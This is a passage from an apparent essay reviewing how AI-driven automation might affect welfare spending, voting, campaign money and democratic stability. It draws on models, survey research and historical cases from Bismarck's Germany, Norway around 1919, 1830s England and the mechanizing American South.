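Voters may also want low taxes on capital for their own benefit. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* (Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, 2024) uses figures from the US economy to model a country where workers are the majority and own no capital. The workers choose a capital tax of 45.4 percent, compared with an actual American average of 31.9 percent between 2007 and 2019. Automation then lowers labor's share of income from 60 to 50 percent over several decades. Transfers to workers rise from 14.6 to 18.2 percent of GDP, and since output nearly doubles, the payments more than double in real terms.

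But transfers fall before they rise. The workers vote to cut the capital tax at the start, because faster investment will raise their wages and their later transfers. Although the workers set the policy solely for their own benefit, it makes them only 0.7 percentage points better off than a fixed tax would, while the owners gain 21.6 points.

In Atolia and colleagues' model, the long-run tax rate doesn't rise with automation. This is a reason for caution about the 90 percent figure, which comes from a model where nobody has to decide whether to invest. But the workers in Atolia and colleagues' model still earn wages, which rise by 69 percent. People with no wages would gain less from waiting, so they would presumably be less patient.

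### Insurance against losing a job

In the basic model everyone gets the same payment, but much of real welfare spending goes only to people who have lost their income. Karl Ove Moene and Michael Wallerstein, whose work Lind describes, asked how that changes the vote. In their model, middle-class people move in and out of work by chance, and vote on how much to spend and how much of it to reserve for people without jobs.

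People insure the income they have, so someone who earns 70 and can buy cover at a fair price will want a benefit of about 70. If the wage falls to 40, a benefit of 40 is enough, and the premium for more would be harder to afford. A poorer median voter therefore wants more money for everyone but less generous unemployment insurance. Moene and Wallerstein find that where inequality starts out low, the fall in demand for insurance is the stronger effect, so a rise in inequality shrinks total transfers. Above a certain level of inequality, a further rise increases them, as the usual theory predicts. Relatively equal countries could therefore cut support in the early stages of automation and expand it later.

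AI would also change who faces the risk. Once everyone knows whose skills are obsolete, workers with secure jobs lose the motive Leicht described, of paying for insurance they can imagine needing. Boix expects voters with permanent jobs to turn against a basic income for this reason, since successful welfare states have relied on sharing risks. The best time to pass such a program may be while people are frightened but don't yet know who will lose out.

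### Votes cast for other reasons

People with modest incomes sometimes oppose redistribution because they expect to become richer. The economists Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed that this can be rational even for many people at once. If each person's income next year is ten times the square root of this year's, which helps the poor catch up, the mean in the five-group example falls from 100 to about 92. Someone who earns 90 now, below the mean, will earn about 95 next year, above it, and so would lose from a redistributive tax that lasts. Full automation would remove one of the main reasons for people below the mean to side with those above it, because they could no longer hope to move into better-paid jobs.

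Issues such as religion and race would still be obstacles to redistribution. In the economist John Roemer's analysis of elections about both taxes and religion, a secular left-wing party can win over secular voters with high incomes by promising lower taxes, so it drops its most redistributive plans even though most voters would gain from them. Woojin Lee and Roemer found that moral issues explained much of why Americans didn't vote along economic lines in 2004. Race can divide poorer voters in a similar way.

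Work itself may become an issue of this kind. *What is Work For?* (2026) considers what work gives people besides money as an explanation for why people who would gain financially from redistribution often vote for right-wing populists. Voters who miss having a job might prefer a candidate who promises to bring jobs back over one who promises larger government payments.

Some displaced workers may not vote. Chugunova, Keller and Samila, in *Structural Shocks and Political Participation in the US*, compared more than 3,200 American counties between 2000 and 2016. Industrial robots and Chinese imports reduced incomes by similar amounts, but turnout fell in counties more exposed to robots and not in those more exposed to imports. A survey experiment traced the difference to beliefs about whether government intervention could help. If the poorest fifth in the five-group example stayed home, the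 middle of the remaining voters would lie between the groups earning 70 and 120. A voter halfway between them, at 95, wants a tax of only 5 percent. Telling people that automation is unstoppable could therefore reduce redistribution by convincing them that voting is pointless.

### When money counts as well as votes

Until the early 1990s, the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave between 10 and 15 percent of all contributions to federal election campaigns, according to Boix. By 2012 their share was 40 percent, four times as much as labor unions gave.

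A small change to the model shows how much this could matter. Suppose policy is a compromise between the median voter and the owner of the average dollar, whose income is far above the mean because rich people own most dollars. In the five-group example, that owner has an income of about 168. Now suppose that after automation, 90% of people have an income of 10 and 10% have an income of 910, which keeps the mean at 100. That raises the income of the owner of the average dollar to about 829.

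| Weight of money in the compromise | Tax before automation | Tax after automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 90% |
| 5% | 25% | 49% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% |

With no money in politics, automation triples the tax, but if money has a weight of only 10 percent, automation cuts the tax by more than half. This is because concentrated wealth gives the majority more to gain from redistribution but the minority much more to lose. The example exaggerates the effect by assuming that all rich people want the same thing and that each extra dollar buys as much influence as the last. Still, it shows that the theory's main prediction can reverse even when elections are free and nearly everyone's vote counts.

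Automation may also change how much effort firms and workers put into politics. In the model in *Automation and redistribution*, they compete over the economy's output after producing it, and the effort each makes depends on what kind of automation has occurred. Boix expects AI companies that need few workers to resist broad public spending.

Voters and owners would also disagree about automation itself. Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), in *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, compare a democracy, where each person has one vote, with a plutocracy, where each dollar has one. Households prefer more automation the more of their income comes from capital. These invented numbers show how the comparison works for a median household, which has 90 percent of the average wage and 20 percent of the average capital income, and a rich household, which has 1.2 times the average wage and five times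 the average capital income:

| Automation | Output per household | Labor share | Median household's income | Rich household's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100 | 60% | 62 | 272 |
| Medium | 110 | 50% | 60.5 | 341 |
| High | 105 | 35% | 47 | 385 |

The medium level produces the most, but the median household does best with less automation and the rich household with more. Jacobs and Zamparelli find the same pattern when wealth is more concentrated than labor income. A democracy automates less than a competitive market would, and a plutocracy may automate too much. Both gaps widen as wealth becomes more concentrated. When they calibrate the model to American data, changing the political system causes "quantitatively large shifts in the labor share". They also find that, under plausible conditions, the market automates more than is best for society.

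Voters therefore have a choice that the basic model leaves out. They can accept automation and tax the profits, or they can protect the jobs. Senator Josh Hawley has already called for a ban on self-driving cars and trucks. Protection is likely to appeal to voters who doubt that transfers funded by that tax would last, since a wage doesn't depend on the next budget.

### Sharing with people who can't vote

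Yglesias expects elected leaders to spread the gains from AI widely at home if American democracy survives. He is much less hopeful about people in poor countries. Rich countries have rarely made large, lasting transfers to them, and nearly every country that escaped poverty started by selling cheap labor to richer customers, usually in clothing factories. That route could close if robots can sew clothes for less, because nobody will pay extra for socks made by people.

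Immigration becomes harder to defend for the same reason. Its supporters now argue mainly that immigrants fill jobs and pay taxes. If there were no demand for their labor, admitting them would mean paying them benefits, which Yglesias describes as redistribution "from voters to nonvoters". He also worries that poor countries could be left exporting raw materials, with the proceeds going to whoever controls the government.

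Voting theory leads naturally to this conclusion, because foreigners are in the same position as poor Europeans before they got the vote. They could gain a great deal from redistribution but can't remove anyone from office. The forecast may be too bleak about technology, since cheap AI could bring good medical advice, teaching and engineering to places that have never had them, as Yglesias acknowledges. But those benefits would come from falling prices and wouldn't give poor countries any claim on the profits.

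### Whether democracy depends on useful citizens

So far the argument has taken elections for granted. The review by von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, collects the main explanations for why democracies arose and lasted, then asks what advanced AI would do to each. Many of them describe democracy as something that rulers accepted because it was useful to them:

| Why rulers or states gained from democracy | What AI may change |
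|---|---|
| People who can vote are more willing to serve in mass armies and pay for wars. | Automated weapons reduce the need for recruits. |
| Growing industries need educated workers. | AI does more of the skilled work. |
| Democracies may be better at innovation, though studies disagree. | AI does much of the research under any government. |
| Democracies handle information better than central planners. | AI can process huge amounts of information in one place. |

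Some striking evidence supports the military explanation, since most European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars. Governments needed millions of people to risk their lives, and the vote was a credible way to reward them. Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason governments extended the vote, partly because countries with heavily armed populations are hardly more likely to be democratic. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the same reforms.

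Together, these explanations make a serious case against the hopeful forecast. If elites accepted elections in exchange for soldiers and skilled workers, they no longer need that exchange once machines can replace both, just as a poorer majority starts to want higher taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues' result that owners may come to prefer a coup also supports this case.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes this reasoning to its extreme. Carvalho argues that financial capital, skilled people and ordinary workers have always depended on one another, but that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

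Losing democracy wouldn't necessarily end all welfare provision. Von Knebel suspects that the most stable autocracies could be those that buy support with basic services, as the Gulf states do. People under such governments might live well, but they would have no way to object if the services stopped.

The best reply is that rich democracies have tended to last. Boix counts 69 cases between 1800 and 2007 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, and none in countries above $10,000. One explanation is that rich people mind taxes less when they have more. Suppose an owner's income grows tenfold while the tax rate doubles from 30 to 60 percent. The owner still has nearly six times as much to spend as before, and so has little reason to risk a civil war over taxes.

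Boix considers whether wealth protected democracy in the twentieth century only because wealthy countries were also fairly equal, in which case growing inequality could remove the protection. Boix doubts this, citing research on every sovereign country since 1900 which found that high levels of development cancel the effect of inequality on democratic stability. But all of those rich countries needed workers, so the research can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing workers any better than the history of social spending can. Von Knebel cites less reassuring research, which found that development makes democratic decline less likely to begin but doesn't help to stop it, and that only about a fifth of democracies that start to decline avoid a breakdown.

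Another reply is that elections can reverse the damage before democracy collapses. Politicians who fear losing office respond to voters whose incomes are collapsing, and if the response works, inequality falls and the rich have less reason to turn against democracy. Boix calls this "re-equilibration" and thinks it can work as long as the shock is not too sudden and the rich haven't already used their money to gain control of politicians.

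Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe the same process in reverse. Inequality increases public discontent and the influence of elites. Both weaken democracy, and a weaker democracy is less able to reduce inequality. They think a shock such as mass displacement could rapidly accelerate this. *When the Robots Rise*, an earlier essay in The National Interest, argues that redistribution could save the middle class and democracy, but that elites will fight it harder the more they have to lose. These accounts differ from Boix's mainly on timing. Redistribution is easiest before wealth is very concentrated, when most voters don't yet need it. Bell and Korinek therefore want reforms such as public campaign financing and limits on officials moving into industry.

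AI may also increase some of the leverage ordinary people have. *The AI curse* (2026), an opinion essay in The Korea Times, points out that data centers need land, water, electricity and local permission. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed building one in their own area. Local opposition can delay a company that is in a hurry. But residents can refuse only because the law lets them, so their leverage depends on democracy and can't do much to protect it. This leverage also shrinks once the data centers are running.

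Nobody knows how much of democracy's success came from the usefulness of its citizens. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the leverage people gained from industrialization as historically unusual, but notes that scholars accept no single theory of what caused democracy. The replies are fairly convincing against a sudden collapse in a rich country, but weaker against a slow shift of influence toward money, because voters can go on electing governments while it happens. In the compromise between votes and dollars, giving money a weight of 10 percent was enough to keep the tax low.

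### What the theory predicts

As long as elections decide policy, voting theory predicts more welfare provision than today. In the basic model, transfers could reach half of mean income. In Atolia and colleagues' model, which allows for investment, they would be closer to a fifth of GDP after partial automation. Either level would make people better off in real terms if AI produced strong growth.

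The money would go mainly to voters in the middle, so a basic income or universal services would do better than means-tested assistance for a poor minority. Foreigners and recent immigrants without the vote would get little. So would displaced workers if they remained a minority, unless the majority feared losing their own jobs. Pensioners would probably keep their benefits because they vote, whether or not anyone needs their work.

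Provision should change faster than labor-power theory predicts, because a government can lose power at the next election. It would change within one or two elections after the median voter's income fell, but perhaps not before. Taxes on capital could even fall at first, because workers want investment or still expect to benefit from AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* finds that people in western Europe whose jobs are more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution and of the left. This fits the theory if they are right to expect higher wages. It would count against the theory if they kept voting the same way after their wages had fallen.

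The clearest evidence against the theory would be a country that kept free elections while its median income fell well behind the mean for three or four elections in a row, without any rise in the real value of transfers to middle-income households. Researchers would have to define a free election beforehand and measure turnout and campaign money from the start. Otherwise, defenders of the theory could dismiss any contrary result by saying the elections hadn't really been free.

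## Historical cases: Germany, Norway, England and the American South

No country has had an economy without work, so no one has been able to test the four theories directly. But some governments have had to decide how to treat workers they feared, and others what to do with workers employers no longer needed. The governments of Germany in the 1880s and Norway after the Russian Revolution feared organized labor. In England in the 1830s and the American South in the 1950s and 1960s, machines took over work that farm laborers had done by hand.

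One country's history can show who opposed a reform and then changed sides, what they said in private, and whether provision grew without something that a theory treats as essential. Nobody can rerun that history with one cause missing, so it can't show how much each cause contributed.

### Bismarck's insurance and Bismarck's ban

The Anti-Socialist Law of 1878 banned socialist associations, meetings and newspapers in Germany. The chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, pushed it through after two attempts on the emperor's life, and the police also used it to break up most trade unions. Socialists could still run for the Reichstag, the national parliament. Bismarck introduced the world's first national system of social insurance for workers while the ban was in force.

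| Law | What workers got | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1883 | Medical care, and half the usual wage for up to 13 weeks of sickness | Workers two thirds, employers one third |
| 1884 | Up to two thirds of the wage after an accident at work | Employers |
| 1889 | A pension for the disabled and for people over 70 | Workers and employers equally, with a state subsidy |

Bismarck himself linked the ban to the insurance, and his reasoning matches preemption theory. In the emperor's message to the Reichstag in November 1881, he argued that repressing socialists would not be enough and that the state also had to improve workers' lives. In private he said that people who expect a pension are more contented and easier to handle.

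Historians still dispute how much weight those words deserve, because Bismarck had other aims as well. The German Empire was only ten years old in 1881, and he wanted workers to feel that they owed something to it. He first proposed that the state pay part of the premiums, but the Reichstag refused. He also told Theodor Lohmann, the official who drafted much of the legislation, that accident insurance mattered less to him than the occupational associations that would run it, which might one day supplement or replace the parliament. Some heavy industrialists also wanted accident insurance. A law of 1871 allowed injured workers to sue if they could prove that the employer was at fault, and a steelmaker, Louis Baare, had drafted an insurance plan to end such lawsuits.

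The laws that Bismarck refused to pass are also evidence of his motives. Workers wanted limits on working hours and on Sunday work, and he opposed both as interference in the running of factories. His three insurance laws gave workers money when they were sick, injured or old but left employers in control of the workplace. The Social Democrats voted against all three.

Germany therefore fits labor-power theory poorly, at least as an account of how welfare states begin. The unions were mostly illegal, the left had no share of power, and its deputies opposed the reform. A defender could reply that Bismarck would have been unlikely to pursue reform if workers hadn't been organizing. That is probably true, but it turns the theory into a version of preemption.

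The policy failed to preempt the socialists, whose share of the vote rose from about 6 percent in 1881 to nearly 20 percent in 1890. The Anti-Socialist Law lapsed that year and Bismarck lost office, but later governments kept the insurance and extended it. Since the socialists kept growing, nobody can tell whether the insurance lasted because the threat continued or because voters and officials had got used to it.

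### Norway during and after the fear of revolution

The evidence on motives is much better for Norway, partly because some of it comes from meeting minutes that the participants expected to destroy. *Reforming to Survive* (Rasmussen and Knutsen 2022) combines these minutes with police and military files and parliamentary records from 1915 to 1924. Norway also stayed neutral in the First World War, so its politicians had no returning mass army to reward.

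Radicals took over the Norwegian Labor Party in March 1918 and reserved the right to use "revolutionary mass-action". In 1919 the party joined Comintern, which Russia's new Communist government had founded to spread revolution. Historians disagree about how serious the radicals were, but the government took them seriously. Prime Minister Gunnar Knudsen set up a secret security commission, and the army prepared units that excluded potential sympathizers from the lower classes. In 1920 Knudsen's Conservative successor told his party's members of parliament who should govern if revolutionaries removed the cabinet. His list began with two politicians, including his rival Knudsen, and ended with a civil servant in the finance department.

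Members of parliament quickly changed their minds about the eight-hour day. In 1915 parliament rejected it by 70 votes to 20, and the employers' federation opposed any legal limit on adults' hours. In 1918 a third of members voted for it. In the summer of 1919 both chambers passed it by acclamation. Thirty-one members who had voted against it the year before still held their seats, so turnover doesn't explain the result.

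The head of the employers' federation had explained the change to his board that January. In the past, he said, the federation would have fought such a demand with everything it had, but if employers resisted now, the workers might try to take power. "We must make sure that we can save that which can be saved," he told the board. The concession was expensive because two thirds of union members worked 54 hours a week or more, and the law did not let employers cut daily wages to match the shorter day. A worker who went from 54 hours to 48 on the same pay got a 12.5 percent hourly raise.

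By 1923 the radicals had lost a major strike and the Labor Party had left Comintern. What happened to each concession after that depended largely on how far it had got:

| Concession | While the fear lasted | Once it had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-hour day | Law in 1919 | Stayed |
| Proportional elections, which gave Labor a fairer share of seats | Constitutional change in 1919 | Stayed |
| Paid leave | An arbitrator raised it from 6 days to 14 | Down to 8 days in 1922 |
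| Old-age pensions | Parliament accepted the principle in 1919 | Act of 1923, which never took effect |
| State ownership of industry | A commission began work in 1919 | Parliament withdrew its funding in 1923 |

Rasmussen and Knutsen conclude that reforms survived if parliament had enacted them in time, and that politicians dropped the rest when they no longer felt threatened. The timing fits this well, but the reforms also differed in other ways. State ownership was far more radical than a shorter working day, and conservatives would have resisted it in any year. The eight-hour day was also a goal of the International Labour Organization, which was founded in 1919 to set common labor standards. Pensions are a fairer test of their conclusion, because Conservatives had helped design the scheme and their own minister defended it as "policy aimed at the preservation of society". The scheme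 still came to nothing, though worries about public budgets in a poor decade may have contributed.

Norwegians finally got pensions in 1936, when a Labor government took out the old plan, reduced the benefits and passed it. Fear of revolution had produced a promise, and it took a party that wanted pensions to keep it. Paid leave is instructive in a different way. It depended on bargaining agreements, not on a statute, and it shrank as soon as the unions lost a fight. If people are about to lose their leverage, this is a good reason to get concessions into law first. (Elites face a commitment problem, as preemption theory explains, and Norwegian workers who accepted promises in place of laws found out what that meant.)

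Preemption and labor-power theory also overlap considerably in this case. The revolutionaries whom Norwegian elites feared were union members, and the government's security planners worried most about strikers cutting off its control of the country. The planners also doubted their own soldiers. The reliable units had roughly 8,500 men, with another 4,500 in support, and a communist lawyer who studied the prospects for revolution in 1922 thought that perhaps only 3,000 men in the army would do their duty. AI could reduce worries about both strikes and soldiers' loyalty.

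### The same pattern in other countries

Norway could be an exception, and Rasmussen and Knutsen admit that they chose it partly because they read Norwegian. They therefore looked for the same pattern across the world. To measure the threat of revolution in each country, they recorded whether Russia had invited a union or party from that country to Comintern's first congress in 1919. The organizers invited only groups they considered truly revolutionary, so an invitation serves as a rough expert opinion of the threat. It was also a signal that local elites could see.

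The main outcome was the legal working week for men in industry. In the years up to 1925, it was about 10.8 hours shorter in countries with an invitation, after accounting for income, population, lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes from year to year. These countries were also about 40 percentage points more likely to pass a law in 1919 that cut working hours. Their industrial workers gained coverage under roughly 1.5 to 2.4 more social programs, on an index that in practice ran from 0 to 5.

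The result for working hours held up when Rasmussen and Knutsen controlled separately for the share of the population in the armed forces, membership in the International Labour Organization, inflation, social democratic parties, union membership and the level of democracy. They also repeated the test with false invitation dates in various years between 1889 and 1918, and found no significant effect for any of those years. This makes it less likely that the invited countries were already moving toward shorter hours.

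The 10.8-hour estimate is good evidence that frightened governments passed laws, but it probably exaggerates how much time workers gained. Rasmussen and Knutsen entered a 72-hour week where no law limited hours, so a country that passed its first 48-hour law shows a drop of 24 hours even if most people had been working 54. A difference of 40 percentage points in the chance of such a drop would by itself produce a gap of nearly 10 hours.

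Further tests in Rasmussen and Knutsen's *Online Appendices for Reforming to Survive* give mixed results. They built an artificial Norway from countries that got no invitation, weighted to match the real Norway's working hours before 1919, and the two diverged sharply after that year. In 1925 invited countries paid sickness benefits for about 16 to 28 weeks longer than uninvited ones. But nearly all the invitations went to Europe, and outside it the effect on hours is not statistically significant once the model allows for lasting differences between countries. The effect also shrinks to a statistically insignificant 3.4 hours in a test that measures threat by attendance at the congress and controls for union membership. That test covers only 25 countries, and the version based on invitations still finds a large effect. This comparison comes closest to separating fear of revolution from the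 ordinary strength of unions, but its results are inconclusive.

Russian leaders might also have invited countries where reform was already likely. To address this, Rasmussen and Knutsen predicted the invitations from the signing of a radical antiwar manifesto in 1915, before the revolution. The estimated effect grew to about 15 to 21 hours. But countries with radical socialists in 1915 probably also had energetic labor movements, which could have won shorter hours even if no one had feared revolution.

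The gap in legal hours was still about 12 hours in 1923 and had shrunk to between three and five by 1989. Communist parties, which were more common in countries that had sent delegates to Comintern, seem to explain the part of the gap that lasted. In data up to 1988, the effect of an invitation falls from 4.6 hours to 2.6 when the model includes these parties, and is no longer statistically significant. Rasmussen and Knutsen see the parties as a continuing threat. But communist parties also ran in elections and organized unions, so the result is also consistent with voting theory and labor-power theory.

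Some governments relied mainly on repression rather than concessions, including Japan and the United States, which were both on the list of invitations. Rasmussen and Knutsen suspected that autocracies would repress more, but their preliminary tests did not clearly support this. They can show that fear often led to reform in these years, but they cannot show when it leads to repression instead.

### England's surplus laborers

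English farm laborers also frightened their rulers in 1830, but ended up with less. After the wars with France ended in 1815, southern and eastern England had more laborers than farmers could use, because soldiers had come home, the population was growing, and grain prices had fallen. Threshing, or beating the grain out of the harvested stalks with a hand tool, had kept many men in work through the winter, but farmers were now buying machines to do it.

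A national law dating from 1601 entitled poor people in England to support from their parish, which taxed local property to pay for it. Many southern parishes topped up low wages according to the price of bread and the size of the family. Poor relief was generous by the standards of the time, and in some years it cost around 2 percent of national income.

In late August 1830, laborers in Kent destroyed a threshing machine. Over the following months, protests spread through more than 20 counties. Protesters demanded higher wages and sent threatening letters signed by an invented "Captain Swing". The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots were more likely in places with threshing machines, and that this effect was weaker where there were other jobs nearby. Some farmers gave in, raised wages and put their machines away. The government sent troops and tried about 2,000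 people. It hanged 19 of them and shipped nearly 500 to Australia.

Parliament then made relief harsher. Under the Poor Law of 1834, able-bodied people were supposed to get help only inside a workhouse, where life had to be less attractive than the worst-paid job outside. Local officials often ignored the rule and kept giving people money at home. Total spending on relief still fell from about £7 million in 1832 to about £4 million in 1837, partly because good harvests made bread cheaper.

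Preemption theory in its simple form predicts the opposite. The riots were the largest rural unrest in living memory, and they were worst in counties where relief was already common. Many landowners concluded that relief encouraged idleness and insubordination. Later historians found that the official inquiry behind the law had misused its evidence and that parishes had mostly topped up wages because wages were low. The sequence fits the newer model by Acemoglu and colleagues better, since a state that can easily put down a revolt doesn't have to make concessions to prevent one.

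Voting theory also fits this case. The electoral reform of 1832 gave the vote to better-off townsmen and tenant farmers, many of whom paid the tax that funded relief. Farm laborers did not get the vote until 1884. They also had almost no unions. In 1834 a court sentenced six laborers from Tolpuddle in Dorset to transportation for swearing a secret oath when they formed one.

Industrial-need theory can explain why relief had been generous. The economic historian George Boyer argues that grain farmers used relief to keep laborers in the parish over the winter so that they would be there for the harvest, while other taxpayers covered part of the cost. Farmers still needed the laborers in August because machines hadn't yet taken over reaping. English laborers were therefore surplus for only part of the year, but that was enough to make them look like a burden.

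All of these explanations predict cuts, so the English case doesn't show which is right. It is mainly evidence against the idea that displaced people can rely on disorder alone.

### Cotton, paternalism and federal welfare

In the American South, employers' need for workers held welfare back. Alston and Ferrie (1985), in *Labor Costs, Paternalism, and Loyalty in Southern Agriculture*, argue that Southern legislators resisted the early federal welfare state because landowners wanted farm labor to stay cheap and dependent. Cotton took a lot of handwork, and supervising the workers was expensive. It was cheaper for landowners to secure their loyalty by looking after them in ways that wages did not cover.

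Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, treat this as an unwritten contract. Workers served faithfully and stayed with the landowner, who in return provided things that money couldn't easily buy. The most valuable, according to Alston and Ferrie (1999), was protection from violence. Most of the workers were Black, and courts would not enforce their civil rights, so they had much to gain from a powerful white patron. A federal pension would have given them some security without the patron.

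As an invented example, suppose a planter employs 20 families and, once a federal program exists, would have to pay each family 30 dollars more a year to keep it loyal. The program would cost the planter 600 dollars a year. If machines then reduce the workforce to two families, the cost falls to 60 dollars, which is hardly worth a fight in Congress. In the model, the planter can therefore stop opposing the program without a change in attitude.

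Landowners had the power to act on this interest. Few Black Southerners could vote, elections in most of the region had only one serious party, and long-serving Southern Democrats ran important committees in Congress. The Social Security Act of 1935 excluded farm and domestic workers from old-age and unemployment insurance. Southern members also helped remove a requirement that states pay the elderly poor enough for decency and health. Alston and Ferrie found their argument consistent with the record on these federal programs and on the states' own old-age pensions and aid to mothers.

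Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all by 1970. Alston and Ferrie argue that landowners lost their economic reason for paternalism, and that Southern congressmen allowed welfare programs to expand in ways that suited them. The food stamp program, which helps poor people buy groceries, became permanent in 1964, and public health insurance for the old and the poor followed in 1965. Workers got more public support as employers needed them less, which is the reverse of what industrial-need theory predicts for AI.

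### Objections, migration and civil rights

Congress may instead have excluded farm and household workers from old-age insurance in 1935 for administrative reasons. Treasury officials had told Congress that they could not practically collect payroll taxes from scattered farms and households, and several European countries had also begun by leaving such workers out. Congress brought many farm workers into old-age insurance in 1950 and 1954, when people still picked most cotton by hand. That is somewhat earlier than we would expect if Southern landowners were blocking federal benefits until machines replaced hand labor.

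Southern states could also be generous to people who weren't needed as laborers. From the 1880s, they paid Confederate veterans and widows pensions that, at their peak, took up 10 to 20 percent of some state budgets. Spending rose after rival parties gained votes. The pensions went to white people, whose votes the ruling Democrats could lose. Landowners' interest in cheap labor may explain why Black workers got nothing, but competition for votes better explains who received pensions.

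Migration makes it hard to say which change came first. Roughly 6 million Black Southerners moved to the North and West between 1910 and 1970. Many left because machines had replaced them on the land, but others left for better wages and greater safety, and their departure gave planters more reason to buy machines. The migrants could vote in Chicago and Detroit, where politicians of both parties wanted their support. Landowners who no longer needed the remaining families may have welcomed better benefits in the North that would draw them away.

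The civil rights movement was changing the South in the same years. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gave Black Southerners legal protection, which made a landowner's protection less valuable, and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 gave them the vote. The Democrats had won so many seats in 1964 that they could pass much of their program over Southern objections. Southern congressmen may have let welfare expand, as Alston and Ferrie argue, or they may have been outvoted. Mechanization, migration, voting rights and the Democratic landslide all came within about 15 years, so the history of one region isn't enough to separate their effects.

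Events in Mississippi suggest that farm mechanization removed an obstacle to welfare but did little else. In the winter of 1962, officials in Leflore County stopped handing out federal surplus food while Black residents were trying to register to vote. Planters needed fewer and fewer workers, but white officials still had a political use for Black residents' dependence. In 1967, doctors who visited the Mississippi Delta found children going hungry. The state's cash benefits for poor families remained among the lowest in the country for decades. Federal programs brought real gains, but the national government that created them answered mostly to voters elsewhere.

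### Two precedents for workers nobody needed

England and the South come closer than Germany or Norway to what AI might do, and they turned out differently.

| | England in the 1830s | The American South in the 1950s and 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Work that machines took over | Winter threshing | Cotton picking |
| Who paid for support | Local property owners and tenants | Largely taxpayers in the rest of the country |
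| Votes of the displaced | None | Few before 1965, but migrants to the North could vote |
| Employers' interest before the machines | Keeping relief, so that laborers stayed for the harvest | Blocking benefits, so that laborers stayed dependent |
| What happened to provision | Parliament cut it | Congress expanded it, though it stayed low in the South |

Who paid probably mattered as much as who could vote. English farmers and landowners had to pay to support the laborers they didn't hire, and they had strong influence in Parliament. Southern landowners could let the federal government support people they had stopped employing, at little cost to themselves. AI would combine features of both cases. Displaced workers in a democracy could vote, unlike the English laborers. But the income left to tax would belong mostly to the owners of the machines, so the people who had stopped needing workers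 would also be paying to support them, as in England.

Labor did not become fully irrelevant in either case. English laborers could look for work in the growing factory towns, and Southern ones could move to Detroit. Because other employers still wanted them, fewer people needed support, and those who left gained a new source of leverage. If labor were fully irrelevant, displaced people would have no other employers to turn to and would have to rely on the votes they already had.

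## Statistical studies of voting rights and social spending

Workers who won the vote in Europe were often building unions and parties at the same time, and many had just come home from a war, so the vote may not have caused any pensions that followed. To isolate the effect of the vote, researchers need cases in which people gained the vote and little else. The few good cases mostly show governments spending more on what the new voters wanted. It is harder to tell whether governments would have done the same for people whose work nobody needed.

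### Countries that became democracies

The broadest evidence comes from *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013), which covers 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. The paper classes each country as a democracy or a nondemocracy in each year, then tests whether countries that became democratic changed more than the others did. This is better than comparing democracies with nondemocracies, which differ in too many other ways.

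In the long run, democracy was associated with an increase of about 16 percent in tax revenue as a share of GDP, so a country that used to collect 20 percent of GDP would end up collecting about 23 percent. The estimate held up after controlling for unrest, war and education. But there was no robust effect on inequality, which fell after democratization by some measures and not by others.

Poor data on inequality may be part of the reason. Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest that democracy can make incomes less equal by opening up opportunities. Apartheid South Africa kept most Black workers out of skilled jobs, and once they could compete for those jobs, some did much better than others. The middle class may also use its votes to take money from both the rich and the poor. Taxes and inequality both tended to rise after democratization where the middle class was relatively well off, which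 fits this idea. Full automation might weaken this effect, because much of the middle class would live on transfers too.

Acemoglu and colleagues stress that these results are correlations. Tax revenue is also a rough measure of social provision, because governments spend it on soldiers and roads too.

### How elites keep power after losing the vote

Elections give people formal power, but elites can get their way by other means. They can lobby, take over political parties, control the local police or pay armed groups. Constitutions and judges may protect their property, and they can threaten a coup, move their money abroad or evade taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that elites may invest more in these methods because they have lost formal power.

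Suppose that voters would tax landowners 100 million a year, and that landowners could cut the tax to 20 million by spending 30 million on politicians and sheriffs. They would then pay 50 million in all instead of 100 million. If voters wanted only 40 million, it would be cheaper for landowners to pay the tax, so elites resist most when voters would take the most from them.

The country data offer some support for this. Inequality tended to rise after democratization where a few people owned most of the land, and Acemoglu and colleagues read this as a sign that landowners had partly captured the new democracies. AI could concentrate ownership much further, but the owner of a data center has less hold over voters than a landlord has over tenants who could lose their homes.

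### Whether fear produced the votes

If elites extended the vote because they feared revolution, the same fear could have made them spend more, as it did for a while in Norway. Voting rights and social spending would then expand together even if voting rights had no effect on spending.

Fear of revolution probably helped to extend the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938, according to Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*. They measured the threat by counting revolutionary events in other countries, much as the Comintern study used a signal from Moscow. They did not use riots at home because the same political quarrels can cause both riots and reform. In 1848, for example, the Danish king accepted a constitution and a wider franchise after news of revolutions in France and Germany. Danish politics had not caused those revolutions, but the king could learn about his own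 risks from them.

In an earlier version of the paper, Aidt and Jensen (2011) estimated that one more revolutionary event abroad raised the share of potential voters who could vote by just under two percentage points in the average western European country. If the threat stayed that much higher every year, the share would eventually rise by about 33 points. Major reforms happened in fewer than 4 percent of years, and an extra event would roughly double the chance of one that year, to about 8 percent. Events close to home had more effect than distant ones, as one would expect if elites were judging the danger to themselves.

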